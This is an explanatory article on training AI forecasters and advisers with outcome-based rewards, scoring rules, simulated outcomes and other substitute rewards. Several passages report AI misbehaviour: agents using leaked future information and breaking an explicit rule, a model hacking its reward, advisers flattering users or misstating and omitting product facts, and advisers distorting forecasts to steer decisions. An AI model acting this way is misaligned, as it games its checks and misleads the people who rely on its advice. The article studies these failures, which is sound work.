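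On 230 new events, the agent's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. (This version of the score adds up the errors on all possible outcomes and runs from 0 to 2, so these figures aren't comparable with the table.) An agent trained on only one date per event reached 0.668. Training on many dates helped most when the outcome was still far away. More than two weeks before resolution, the advantage was 0.072, compared with 0.017 in the last three days. This is encouraging for AI advisers because people usually need advice early.

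The best version of the agent started afresh on every date instead of revising its earlier forecasts. A version that carried a notebook from one date to the next scored slightly worse, at 0.630. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the reward for each date covered only that day's forecast, so the agent got no reward for writing notes that improved later forecasts.

They also measured how much of the improvement came from better research and how much from better judgement. They had several models forecast from the articles the agent had found before training and from those it found after. The trained agent's articles improved the Brier score by only 0.011–0.016. Given identical articles, the trained agent beat its untrained version by about 0.06, and with no articles it was still 0.035 better. So most of what it had learned was how to turn evidence into a probability. It remained well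 behind the crowd: on a geometric average, the probability it gave to the actual outcome was about two thirds of the crowd's, up from about half before training.

### Level with the experts, mostly by other means

The best AI forecasters are now roughly as good as human experts on questions that resolve within months. The cleanest comparison comes from Metaculus, where professionals and bots answer the same live questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The lead was 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate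 seasonal contest, for the first time.

Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The claim that AI has reached parity on this test is more contested. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute acknowledges that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that it has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, a company that supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, replied in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in the test had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, which is not how they normally work.

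Good Judgment also suspects some systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench supplies the current market price with some of its questions, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, a forum post from August 2026, Dominus calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than the price they were given. After he corrected for the number of tests, none of them, including the superforecasters, had beaten it. A system may therefore need to do little more than repeat the market price to get a respectable score on these questions.

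None of this is strong evidence for training on outcomes, because many of the leading systems combine general-purpose models with elaborate search. Mantic, a British forecasting startup, beat most of the professionals in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup without training a model. In March 2026 it reported that training on about 10,000 resolved questions raised the open model gpt-oss-120b's score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where 0 is the score for always answering 50% and 100 is perfect foresight. The trained model matched the best general models of the time. Its errors also differed from theirs, which made it valuable in combination with other models.

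### One outcome says very little

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. One adviser says 70% and another says 60%. If the event happens, the accurate adviser's Brier score is better by 0.07, and if it doesn't, worse by 0.13. On average the accurate adviser is ahead by

$$0.7 \times 0.07 - 0.3 \times 0.13 = 0.01$$

The standard deviation of this difference is 0.092, about nine times its mean. After ten such questions, the worse adviser still has the better score 35% of the time. For the expected lead to equal two standard errors, the number of resolved questions *n* must satisfy

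$$0.01 = \frac{2\times 0.092}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx 340$$

Even with 340 questions, the measured lead will exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Doubling the number of questions raises that to about 80%. These figures assume that the questions are independent, which would not be true of ten questions about the same election.

Larger errors show up much sooner. If the true chance is *p* and the second adviser is off by *d*, the same calculation gives

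$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

In the launch example, where the honest answer is 40% and the flattering one is 80%, about 24 launches are enough to detect the flattery. So a company that launches products often could catch a flattering adviser from its own records, but not one that shifts every forecast by a few points.

The same noise affects training. An event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, and the algorithm then rewards whichever answers gave it the lowest probability. The rewards favor accurate forecasts only when averaged over many questions. Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty but not for luck, because all the answers are scored against one outcome. Forecasts in AlphaBet also share outcomes, so its 3,965 dated forecasts contain only 1,028 independent ones.

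To stabilize training, many algorithms divide the score differences within each group of answers by their standard deviation, which gives every question similar weight but makes the model overconfident. Suppose the true chance of an event is 90% and the model's answers vary between 85% and 95%. Under the Brier score, 95% scores better than 85% by 0.02 when the event happens and worse by 0.18 when it doesn't. Nine small pushes up balance one large push down, and the model settles around 90%. After the division, all the pushes are the same size, so the nine pushes up outweigh the one push down and the model's forecast rises above 90%.

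An early version of the 14B model did this. With the division, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, the share was 7.9%. Ye and colleagues proved that the division can also distort forecasts with more than two outcomes. In their experiments, it made the probabilities worse, but the model picked the most likely outcome about as accurately as before, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. This result and the comparison of five scoring rules by Turtel and colleagues both show that a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee good forecasts when the training algorithm works badly with it.

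### When the future leaks into the past

A model is only forecasting if it can't see the answer. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish leakage through the evidence from leakage through the model's memory of its training data. Using only events after the model's knowledge cutoff prevents the second kind at the start, but the model can still memorize outcomes while it is being trained to forecast. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once, in chronological order, because on a second pass it essentially learned future outcomes.

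Mantic's result has a weakness of this kind. Its training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, and its test questions came from the second quarter of 2025. The test questions were new to the model, but training on later events could have taught it something about what happened that quarter.

Search results can reveal the outcome a model is supposed to predict. A search engine can return an article dated February that its publisher updated in July, and the ranking of the results can also reflect later events. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore used static monthly snapshots of the news and withheld all articles from the month before each event resolved.

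Questions can also reveal their own answers. Chandak and colleagues had a model write questions from articles that reported the outcomes. The model was told not to reveal the answers, and a second model checked its work, but over 40% of the selected questions still did. Training on these questions made the forecaster worse, possibly because it learned to look for hints that real questions don't contain. Training helped once they rewrote or removed the questions that revealed answers. With further filtering, the forecaster reached the same performance on a third of the data. *Future-as-Label* avoids much of this problem by writing each question from news published before the cutoff.

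A subtler leak comes from choosing only questions that have already resolved. A dataset assembled this way in June would include "Will the chief executive resign by December?" only if she had already resigned. Every such question in the dataset then has the answer yes, and a model can learn that without knowing anything about the company. In 2025 Turtel and colleagues guarded against this by testing only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

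*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily AI agents use leaked information when it raises their score. An agent builds a model to predict which hospital patients will die, and chooses which parts of the patient record to use. Some parts, such as the length of the stay, become known only after the prediction is due. When the instructions asked for the best score and didn't mention when the prediction was due, two models from September 2026, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-astra, used later information in 10 out of 10 runs. Both did so in 0 out of 10 when told to predict at admission and use nothing later.

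An explicit rule is easy to add, and it worked on those two models, but not on every model. In August runs, for which the full logs are missing, an older DeepSeek model broke the rule in 9 runs out of 10 and GPT-4o in 4. A program that traced each input back to its source and date was more dependable, with no errors in 90 test cases. A filter that looked for suspicious column names caught every leak at first, but none after the researchers renamed the columns. But the tracing program relies on what the agent declares about its sources, so a false declaration would get past it.

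AUC, the usual measure of accuracy, can understate the effect of leakage. It measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. On records of about 430,000 real admissions, leakage raised AUC by only 0.07, but it raised another measure, which depends on how many of the patients flagged as high-risk really died, by 0.38. A hospital that looked only at AUC could start using the model and find it far worse at identifying patients who will die than the tests had suggested.

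### Right for the wrong reason

Training reinforces the reasoning along with the forecast, so it can reinforce bad reasoning when the forecast turns out to be right. If the model misreads an article, concludes that an event is 90% likely, and the event happens, training makes similar misreadings a little more likely. This happens often on yes-or-no questions, where a random guess is right half the time.

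To make lucky guesses less likely to be rewarded, Chandak and colleagues ask open questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right name. The model gives one answer and its confidence in it, and the reward combines correctness with a Brier score, much as in RLCR. After training on about 52,000 questions, their 8-billion-parameter model was competitive with much larger commercial models in both accuracy and calibration. The improvement reflects the whole training method, including the cleaner questions, so it is only indirect evidence that open questions reduce the damage from luck.

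The result also depended on supplying the model with evidence. When Ye and colleagues applied this training method to the model behind AlphaBet and let it search for itself, it made fewer searches and read less than before training. It picked the right outcome slightly more often (42.8% of the time, up from 41.6%), but its Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765.

A model's reasoning can also have little to do with its forecast. The reward depends on the final number, so an explanation can deteriorate without reducing the reward. At one stage, the 14B model switched between English and Chinese and left sentences unfinished. Its developers added an automatic check that deducted reward for gibberish and missing explanations and could add some for good ones. This helped, though some broken sentences remained. The check also made the reward depend partly on a rater's opinion again, and a rater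 can prefer an explanation that merely sounds good.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, had a similar problem with a model that predicts which of two research ideas will do better on a benchmark. When trained on outcomes alone, the model hacked the reward and produced incomplete reasoning, so they showed it examples of worked reasoning before training it on outcomes. It then gave coherent explanations and was right 71.35% of the time, compared with 77.1% for a version that gave only the answer.

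The training examples were partly fitted to known results. Some came from GPT-5, and Mule and colleagues kept only those that reached the right answer. Others came from papers whose authors already knew which method had won. Such examples teach a model what a good explanation looks like, but Xu and colleagues warn that a coherent explanation need not describe how the model reached its conclusion. No remedy here comes close to solving this problem. The article-swapping experiment doesn't show that AlphaBet's stated reasons determined its forecasts. It does show that the forecasts depend on what the model has read, since its Brier score was 0.628 with its own articles and 0.765 with none.

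### A better probability is not yet advice

All these models learned to give better probabilities for questions that somebody else had chosen. To decide whether to launch now, wait until spring or change the price, the company in the launch example also needs to compare what would happen under each choice. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that the systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and are preparing a better test.

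Old news can't easily fill this gap because it doesn't record what would have happened if people had chosen differently.

The training also did not put the models under the pressure that leads advisers to flatter. The questions came from news and betting markets, and the prompts did not include a person hoping for a particular answer. A model that has learned to answer 40% to a neutral question might still give a higher number to someone hoping for 80%, especially if its developers later train it on approval as well. Even an accurate forecast does not determine what the person should do. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that working out how to use accurate forecasts may now be a bigger challenge than producing them.

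## What can be rewarded when the outcome is years away?

The events in those experiments resolved within days or months. Someone who asks an adviser whether to retrain as a nurse may need ten years to find out whether the advice was good, and by then the developer will have retired the model that gave it. A government choosing a pandemic policy, or a foundation choosing a research programme, also has few comparable cases to learn from, so luck could explain any one result. Some advice can never be checked against an outcome, because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government rejected.

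A developer who can't wait for the outcome has to reward a substitute that is available sooner. Substitutes are usually less noisy than the outcome, but they can be wrong in the same direction every time, and more data doesn't correct that kind of error.

### Letting the rater see a simulated outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem in the launch example, where the rater scores advice before seeing how it turns out, so optimistic advice can score higher than accurate advice. In its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the rater sees a simulated outcome before scoring the advice.

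1. A user, or a model playing the user, talks to the adviser and decides what to do.
2. A world model, here a language model that predicts consequences, generates what happens next.
3. The rater sees that outcome and says which of two advisers gave the better service.
4. The developer trains the adviser on these comparisons, as in ordinary RLHF.

The theory compares two estimates of *U*, the user's total benefit after the conversation. Each depends on *s*, the state of the world:

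$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,[U], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\,[U]$$

Here *b* is what the rater believes about the world after hearing the advice, and *P* is the world model's estimate. The advice can change *b*, but it can't change *P* if the developers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The advice then affects the simulated outcome only through what the user decides to do, just as it would affect a real outcome.

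Suppose the adviser in the launch example gives an 80% chance of success and the company launches. The world model isn't given that estimate. If it puts the chance of success at 40%, the rater will see a failed launch six times in ten, however enthusiastic the adviser was. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the adviser can't make it more favorable by choosing different words. This is why Liang and colleagues conclude that the method works even when the adviser's own model simulates the outcomes.

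They also calculate how far ahead the simulation has to run. They assume that the benefit in each period lies between fixed limits and that later periods count for less, by a factor γ per period. Stopping after *N* periods then changes the difference in benefit between two advisers by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9 and periods of one year, a ten-year simulation could miss up to 31% of the largest possible difference, and a thirty-year simulation about 4%. These percentages cover only the error from stopping early, not the error from an inaccurate simulation. The proof also assumes that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the user's benefit as the score. Under these assumptions, a long enough simulation brings the rater's choices as close as desired to those of someone who saw the whole future.

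The tests covered three settings, in which the adviser helped the user choose a product, a restaurant or an online course. The adviser could see the features of three options, but the user had to ask about them. The user had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and sometimes also wanted the lowest price. A large model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user and the rater and simulated the outcomes. The advisers were two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

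A user who bought nothing got a benefit of 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature got −1. Otherwise, the benefit was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one cost $1,438 would get 0.77.

The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO trains the adviser with a reward model, as in the RLHF recipe, while DPO trains it directly on the comparisons.

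| Training | When the rater judged | Satisfaction | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the adviser's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the adviser was trained on immediate feedback, users' satisfaction was almost perfect, but on average they would have been better off buying nothing. Their average benefit was −0.71, which means at least 71% of them bought something that lacked the feature they needed. In one conversation, the adviser recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the information it had been given didn't specify the television's resolution. Training on immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered the benefit in the restaurant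 and course settings, while hindsight training raised the benefit.

The human study used Llama-3-8B and 200 participants, who each completed one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used an adviser trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants chose questions from a menu, read answers generated in advance and rated the service. Those who bought the product then learned whether it met the requirement, rated the service again and decided whether to return it.

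| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first ratings would have thought the two advisers were equally good. But the purchases were imaginary, the exercise took about five minutes, and the researchers had told participants what they needed. Real users often don't know what they need, especially when they ask for career advice.

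### Can the adviser simulate a flattering future?

One objection to RLHS is that an adviser that simulates the consequences of its own advice can simulate pleasant ones. The last row of the first table reports a direct test of this. When Llama-2-7B, the adviser's own model, replaced the much larger simulator, the average benefit fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

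This is good evidence for shopping, where the simulator only had to work out whether a product had a particular feature, and a table recorded the right answer. No such table exists for a career, so the simulated outcome would be another forecast that the rater could not check.

Keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt also doesn't stop the adviser from learning the simulator's mistakes. Suppose the simulator gives a type of launch a 60% chance of success when the true chance is 40%, and a launch is worthwhile only above 50%. Training will then reward the adviser for recommending these launches, even if it has no influence on the simulator. If the adviser and simulator are the same model, they probably share that optimism, and training would strengthen it. Hindsight simulation removes the reward for persuading the rater, but it adds no information about the future.

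Raters are still not fully protected from persuasion. In the experiments, they saw the conversation along with the outcome, so an adviser could earn a higher rating by being charming.

Another failure occurred in the experiments. A user wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained adviser mentioned only a $950 model, although it had information that a $770 one also had adjustable racks. The user bought the $950 model, which met the rack requirement. In this version of the method, the rater learns about the chosen product but not the alternatives, so the omission doesn't lower the adviser's reward. Liang and colleagues also tried showing the rater the full information. That is rarely available in real life, since someone who becomes a nurse never finds out how they would have done as a teacher. A simulator could generate the teaching career too, but then the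 reward would depend on two unchecked forecasts.

### Predicting the late result from early signs

A developer can avoid relying on a simulation by waiting a few months and observing something real. Six months after giving career advice, the developer could ask whether the person took the job, still has it and is learning from it. The economist Susan Athey and co-authors proposed combining early measures like these into a surrogate index, a prediction of the long-run outcome. If *S* stands for the early measures, *X* for the person's background and *Y* for the long-run outcome, the index is

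$$\mu(S,X) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S, X\,]$$

The developer estimates μ from old records that contain both the early measures and the final outcome. It can then apply the formula to people who received advice recently, and reward the advice that produces the higher index. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the assumptions that this requires:

- Among people with the same background, chance decides who gets which advice.
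- The advice affects the long-run outcome only through the early measures.
- The early measures predict the outcome equally well in the old records and in the new cases.

Most of the evidence comes from online platforms, which want to know the long-run effects of changes they can test for only a few weeks. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used Netflix experiments to compare an index based on 14 days of data with results measured at 63 days. The two gave the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But the index identified only 79% or 65%, depending on the version, of the changes that were worth launching according to the 63-day results. Overall agreement was still high because most changes weren't worth launching.

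In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the index's estimates of an effect on 18-month revenue became indistinguishable from the actual effect after the first month of data. But choosing whom to target by raw revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice. So it can matter a great deal whether a developer rewards an early measure or the long-run result it predicts.

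*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign, and a simple early version of the long-run measure is often hard to improve on. The exceptions included "hyper-monetization" in games, some pricing experiments and changes to the quality of content. When Facebook disabled some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time fell by 0.5% within three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group.

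These exceptions are a bad sign for AI advisers because people enjoy flattery now, as they do clickbait, and may be worse off for it later. An early indicator is therefore least reliable for detecting flattery, the fault that the developer most wants to remove.

Old records can also mislead because of hidden common causes. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such causes make the index overestimate long-run effects, and that engagement can rise while retention falls. Suppose 60% of people who finish a course soon after receiving career advice are doing well ten years later, compared with 30% of the rest. If 20% finish, the index predicts that 36% of everyone advised will do well. An adviser rewarded by the index could raise the completion rate to 90%, and the prediction to 57%, by recommending a very easy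 course. But if finishing was only a sign of motivation, the true figure would still be 36%.

The third assumption fails once training makes the indicator a target, because the old records describe people who weren't aiming at the index, or whose advisers weren't. Experiments that deliberately change the early measure give better estimates, but Sigerson and colleagues note that learning an index this way takes a large collection of long experiments, which few platforms have. Their experts concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. A developer could at least keep following some of the people advised and correct the index as their results come in.

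### Market prices and the cost of bias

Other rewards can be given before any part of the outcome is known. If people are betting on an event, a developer can score the adviser's forecast against today's market price.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, first measured how much the randomness of outcomes interferes with learning, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version of a small model was rewarded for coming close to the correct answer. For another version, Levy used the correct answer as the percentage chance that a weighted coin would give 100 rather than 0, and scored the model against the result of the toss. After 512 problems, the first version was right about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A model rewarded only for using the correct format reached about 67.5%, so at this scale the second version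 had learned nothing useful from the coin tosses.

Levy then trained models on the prices of the 512 most heavily traded questions on Polymarket. Training improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average logarithmic score, measured against the price, from −1.66 to −0.42. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, scored −0.62. In a separate attempt to train on real outcomes, the models ended up answering 50% to every question.

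The contrast overstates the advantage of prices. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that the outcome-based runs divided rewards by their standard deviation, which is now known to harm calibration, and that this weakens their results. The market price was also both the reward and the test, so the small model, which had learned to imitate the market, would have scored equally well for imitating the market's mistakes.

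Xu and colleagues describe the choice between outcomes and prices as an exchange of variance for bias. An outcome is noisy but correct on average. A price is steadier, but thin trading, herding and traders' errors can push it away from the true probability. If the true probability is *p* and the price is *m*, the expected squared errors are

$$\text{average of } n \text{ outcomes: } \frac{p(1-p)}{n}, \qquad\qquad \text{price: } (m-p)^2$$

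They are equal when *n* = *p*(1 − *p*)/(*m* − *p*)². If the true chance is 40% and the market price is 50%, the average of 24 comparable outcomes is as accurate as the price, and more outcomes make it more accurate. If the price is 42%, matching it takes 600 outcomes. For ten-year advice the number of outcomes is close to zero, so even a fairly biased substitute can be worth using. The same reasoning applies to the other substitutes, and it is also a reason to replace them as outcomes accumulate.

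Market prices are probably worst on the questions where developers need them most. A trader who spots a mistaken price on a ten-year question has to tie up money for years to profit from it, so the mistake may persist. There are also no markets on individual decisions, such as whether a particular person should become a nurse.

### Comparing forecasts with each other

Even without a market, a developer can check whether an adviser's forecasts are consistent with each other. If an adviser gives a company a 60% chance of surviving until 2036 and a 60% chance of failing by then, a bettor could sell the adviser two bets, one paying $1 for each outcome, for $1.20 in total and pay out only $1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses this kind of guaranteed profit, called arbitrage, to measure inconsistency, and adjusts forecasts to remove it. A developer can run the check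 immediately, however distant the forecast date.

But an adviser can be consistent without being right. One that assigns 50% to every yes-or-no question and to its opposite passes this test. So does one that flatters consistently, giving the launch an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure. Xu and colleagues report that inconsistent forecasters tend to be less accurate, but they treat consistency as at most a necessary condition. A reward for consistency would have to be combined with one for informative forecasts.

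When the outcome is years away, forecasters can be rewarded for agreeing with other forecasters. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) introduced one way to do this in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Organizers put people with strong track records into two separate teams and pay each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If the other team's members are good forecasters who are trying to be accurate, the best way to predict their median is usually to estimate the truth as well as possible.

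Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can win with any shared answer. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they agree. They could all do serious modelling and answer 500 million, but they would win the same prize by all answering zero. Karger and colleagues show that the lazy answers stop being stable if the prize is large enough, everyone knows that at least one forecaster will do the work, and the forecasters expect careful work to lead to the same answer.

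In a test of the method, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. Some could win a prize for accuracy, some for matching a panel of superforecasters, and some only by lottery. The table shows errors in standard deviations relative to the lottery group's average, and lower values are better.

| Prize for | Error of the central forecast | Error of the whole range |
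|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Nothing (lottery) | −0.34 | −0.32 |

People scored on how closely they matched the panel did as well on the central forecast as people scored on outcomes, and slightly worse on the whole range. However, the superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing for an accuracy prize. The experiment shows that people forecast well when they try to match experts who have a reason to be right. It is weaker evidence about what happens when nobody's reward depends on an outcome.

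In a second study, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of US COVID-19 deaths under eleven policies and two combinations of policies. This produced a ranking of the policies during the pandemic, when no scoring rule could have done so. Karger and colleagues believe the recommendations hold up in hindsight, but nobody can observe what the untried policies would have done.

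They also list ways to game the method. Two friends on opposite teams can coordinate. A forecaster who expects the others to be too optimistic does best by being too optimistic as well, and one who knows something the others don't does best by ignoring it. They propose a large team to address the last problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

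Fifty copies of one AI model tend to search in the same way and miss the same things, so their errors aren't independent. Each copy can also guess what the others will say without doing much research. If approval training has taught them all to say 80%, reciprocal scoring will reward 80%. The method probably needs different models, at least some of them with good track records on questions that have resolved. Building those records also takes time. According to a post titled *the forecasting proficiency test*, the original Good Judgment Project needed nine months to establish its forecasters' track records.

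*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that rewards forecasters for agreeing with someone who knows more. Forecasters report one after another, and the market has some probability of ending after each report, so nobody knows in advance whose forecast will be last. Nearly all of them are paid according to how close they came to the final forecast. The last forecaster has more information than those before, so the final forecast can be used in place of the actual outcome.

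Honest reporting is provably in the forecasters' interest under this design, but there is little practical evidence for settling markets this way. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took too long, so the organizers paid traders according to the final prices. The market had predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had believed that real results would decide their winnings. According to the review, a market that everyone knows will settle on its own price is a bubble with no fundamental value.

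An AI forecaster can also learn from its own later, better-informed forecasts. In *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026), an agent returns to an unresolved question as new evidence appears and uses the differences between its attempts to improve how it works. In the experiments, this helped more than repeated forecasting alone. A long-range forecaster could start learning this way within weeks, but the differences would not reveal an optimistic bias that stayed the same in every attempt.

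### Marking the method instead of the result

A developer can also reward good forecasting practice. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, examined 150 attempts by leading AI agents at 30 live questions. In attempts with errors such as overstated evidence, the agents picked the right outcome about as often as in attempts without them. Rewarding the agents for outcomes would therefore have reinforced many of these errors.

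Their agent works in stages. After each stage, it writes a summary of its evidence, current probability and open questions, which they call a belief state, then discards the raw search results. Another model, GLM-5.2, marks each stage without access to the outcome. It uses a rubric, a fixed list of criteria, to judge how well the agent searched, weighed its evidence, reasoned, set its probability and kept its notes. The reward is the average mark, from 0 to 1, or −1 for a serious fault such as an invented fact.

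The table shows Brier scores for Qwen3.6, a 35-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. Polymarket-Sim has 126 questions from Polymarket, and 229 ForecastBench questions had resolved.

| Version | ForecastBench | Polymarket-Sim |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Rubric reward, no belief states | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| Belief states and worked examples | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| The same, then rubric reward | 0.151 | 0.147 |
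| Market price | – | 0.134 |

The final version beat several much larger models, including GPT-5.5, which scored 0.184 and 0.205. But most of the improvement on Polymarket-Sim came before the rubric reward was added, and 126 questions are too few to put much trust in the last improvement, from 0.162 to 0.147. Without belief states, the same rubric made the model worse on those questions. When the model was trained with GRPO instead of PPO, the rubric helped even without belief states, and the final version scored 0.176 and 0.160.

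Chai and colleagues prove that an ideal rubric would keep the average direction of training the same as with outcomes while removing noise. The ideal mark for a stage is the amount by which that stage raises the expected final reward. For a real rubric, they show that each stage's training signal is still more accurate than one based on outcomes if

$$b < \sigma_{\text{outcome}} - \sigma_{\text{rubric}}$$

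where *b* limits the error from imperfect marking, and the two σ terms are the standard deviations of the signal with outcomes and with an ideal rubric. With long-range questions, σ<sub>outcome</sub> is likely to be large, so there is more room for error. But averaging over many stages reduces the noise and leaves any consistent bias in place. Nobody has measured *b* for this rubric, and a mark for tidy reasoning need not track the expected reward at all. *FutureWorld* (2026) makes a similar objection to an earlier rubric-based system, because its reward is one step removed from the accuracy that the developers want.

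A judge could apply the rubric to a ten-year forecast today, but the evidence so far comes from questions that resolved much sooner. Polymarket-Sim's questions resolved the day after the agent received them, and the training questions that the researchers wrote themselves resolved within a week. Checking sources and avoiding invented facts should help with forecasts over any time span. It is less clear that a judge can recognize a well-founded probability for an event in 2036, and an adviser trained to satisfy that judge might learn to write forecasts that only look careful.

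## How can advice be scored when it changes the decision?

A company that can make only one of two launches will never see how the other would have gone, so it can't check a forecast about the launch it rejected. The adviser's advice helps determine which launch the company rejects, and therefore which forecasts can be checked.

Suppose launch A would succeed with probability 0.5 and launch B with probability 0.1. The company picks whichever launch the adviser rates higher, then applies the Brier score to the forecast for that launch.

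| Adviser's report | Launch chosen | Chance of success | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 10% (honest) | A | 50% | 0.25 |
| A 5%, B 10% | B | 10% | 0.09 |

The dishonest adviser tells the truth about B, and nobody tests its false claim about A. It gains because an honest forecast of *p* has an expected penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50%. The rule therefore rewards the adviser for making the better option sound worse than it is whenever the worse option is easier to predict.

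Other scoring rules have the same flaw. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm about principals who always take the option that looks best. They proved that no rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single adviser will reveal which option is best.

Paying for improvement on an earlier forecast doesn't ensure honesty either. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who wants to hire the developer more likely to finish a project on time. Current forecasts give developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees with B's forecast but believes A's chance is 70%. If the expert reports this honestly, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because B's forecast was already right. If the expert reports A's chance honestly but claims that B's is below 70%, the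 manager hires A, and the expert earns a reward for correcting A's forecast.

### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to divide the score by that chance. If the principal chooses option *a* with probability φ<sub>a</sub>, the adviser's expected score is

$$\sum_a \phi_a \cdot \frac{1}{\phi_a}\,\mathbb{E}[S(r_a,y_a)] \;=\; \sum_a \mathbb{E}[S(r_a,y_a)]$$

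The probabilities cancel, so the adviser's expected score is the same as if the company had tried every option and scored every forecast. The adviser therefore gains nothing by steering the choice.

Suppose the company makes the higher-rated launch 99% of the time and the lower-rated one 1% of the time. The honest adviser now expects a penalty of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. The adviser that puts A at 5% expects 0.4525 + 0.09 = 0.5425, because its claim about A now counts in full.

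But the rule multiplies the penalty by 100 when the company takes the 1% option. The dishonest adviser gets B launched 99% of the time, with an average penalty of about 0.09, while the honest one usually gets A launched, with a penalty of about 0.25. The dishonest adviser is penalized for its claim only in the remaining 1% of cases, when the company launches A anyway, and the penalty then averages about 45. Over 100 launches, there is a 37% chance that this never happens. Honesty therefore brings a lower penalty on average, but a developer who trains on this rule needs a great deal of data, as Hudson also points out.

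The principal can't avoid this by giving bad options no chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues proved that advisers have a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if every option has a positive probability of being chosen. If the company would never choose B, two advisers who disagree only about B face the same possible payments, so no payment rule can make each of them strictly prefer its own forecast.

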